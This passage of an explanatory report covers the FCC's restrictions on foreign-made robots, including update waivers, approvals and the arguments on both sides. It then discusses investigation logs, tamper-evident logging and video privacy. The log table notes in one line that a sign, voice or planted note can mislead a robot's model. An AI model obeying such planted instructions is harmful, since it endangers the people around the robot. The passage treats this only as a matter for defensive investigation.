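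Owners can keep using their robots, and shops can keep selling models that are already authorised. But rules in force since December 2025 exclude listed equipment from the usual procedure for minor changes, including security updates. Without an exception, manufacturers could not have repaired robots already in use. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore allows software and firmware repairs until at least 1 January 2029.

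The FCC has extended similar waivers for drones and routers, so it may extend this one. But a warehouse that buys a robot in December 2026 and plans to use it for eight years can count on updates for only about the first two years. The waiver also excludes hardware changes, so replacing a flawed radio chip could require separate permission. The FCC first gave such permission for a robot in October, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

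New foreign models can still enter the market if the Department of War approves them. The first four approved were Husqvarna lawnmowers, in September (Vacuum Wars, *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*). Digital Policy Alert's *Addition of foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* lists more approvals up to 2 December.

The best security argument for the restriction is that a manufacturer controls its robots' updates. Signing updates protects a robot from outsiders, but not from the company that holds the signing key. Alden argues in *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* that storing data in the United States wouldn't be enough, because a foreign manufacturer could still withhold updates, switch robots off or take control of them. Alden also thinks it is cheaper to act now than to replace millions of robots later.

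Critics doubt that the approval process will make robots more secure. Justin Stewart, a privacy and security specialist quoted in Consumer Reports' *What the FCC Ban on Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums Means for U.S. Consumers*, points out that it covers company structure, suppliers and plans for American manufacturing, but not encryption or authentication. This is a serious weakness because an American-made robot with the Vision 60's flaws could still get authorisation, while a well-secured new German robot would need an exemption.

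The restriction also faces economic objections. The robotics adviser Georg Stieler warns that start-ups and researchers could lose access to future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist (Demaitre, 2026, *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports*). He notes that years of restrictions on Chinese drones haven't produced a competitive American manufacturer of mass-market consumer drones. Alden replies that researchers can still import up to 4,000 units of each model, although the FCC has proposed cutting this to 40. Some supporters, including the American robot maker Standard Bots, stand to gain from the restriction. Beijing calls it protectionism, according to PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

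### Investigation logs and privacy

After an incident, investigators need to find out whether an attacker, a model error or a mechanical fault caused it, and which other sites are at risk.

| Record | What it helps investigators find out | Private information |
|---|---|---|
| Commands received, with the sender's credential | Who gave the order | Staff names and working hours |
| Model, software and settings, with the date of each change | Whether the robot had the flaw at the time | Little |
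| The model's inputs and proposed actions | Whether a sign, voice or planted note misled it | Faces, voices and patient records |
| Motor commands and joint readings | Whether something changed the action after the model chose it | Little |
| Safety stops and human takeovers | Which protections worked | Staff identities |
| Logins and network connections | How the attacker got in, and where else they could go | Staff accounts |

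The clocks of robots and fleet managers have to be synchronized. If a robot logs a collision with a clock that is two seconds ahead of the fleet manager's, a stop order the fleet manager sent one second after the collision will appear to have come one second before it.

An attacker with administrator rights can alter logs on the robot, so the robot should send copies to a server where it can add entries but not delete them. It can also chain the log entries together with fingerprints, as a security chip does with programs for attestation. If the server saves the latest fingerprint every minute, investigators can detect whether earlier entries were changed afterwards. They still can't trust everything the robot records after the attacker takes over.

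Video takes the most storage and raises the most privacy concerns. A camera recording at 4 megabits a second produces 1.8 gigabytes an hour, while 50 motor records a second at 200 bytes each produce only 36 megabytes. A hospital could keep the motor records for months but overwrite video every ten minutes, saving it only after a safety stop or an alarm. But the hospital would then have no footage of an intrusion that nobody noticed for a week.

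Storing every site's video in one place would make it a tempting target for attackers. The DJI vacuum flaw would have been far more serious if the cameras had been in hospital wards. The hospital should encrypt its video with a key that the manufacturer doesn't have, and require two people to approve access. It should protect model inputs the same way, because a written request can name a patient even if the camera is off.

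To warn other sites, the manufacturer usually needs to share only the software version, the entry point and the signs of an attack. ENISA's reporting template has no field specifically for camera footage or the names of bystanders. If investigators need the video, the hospital should suspend automatic deletion only for the affected robots and times.
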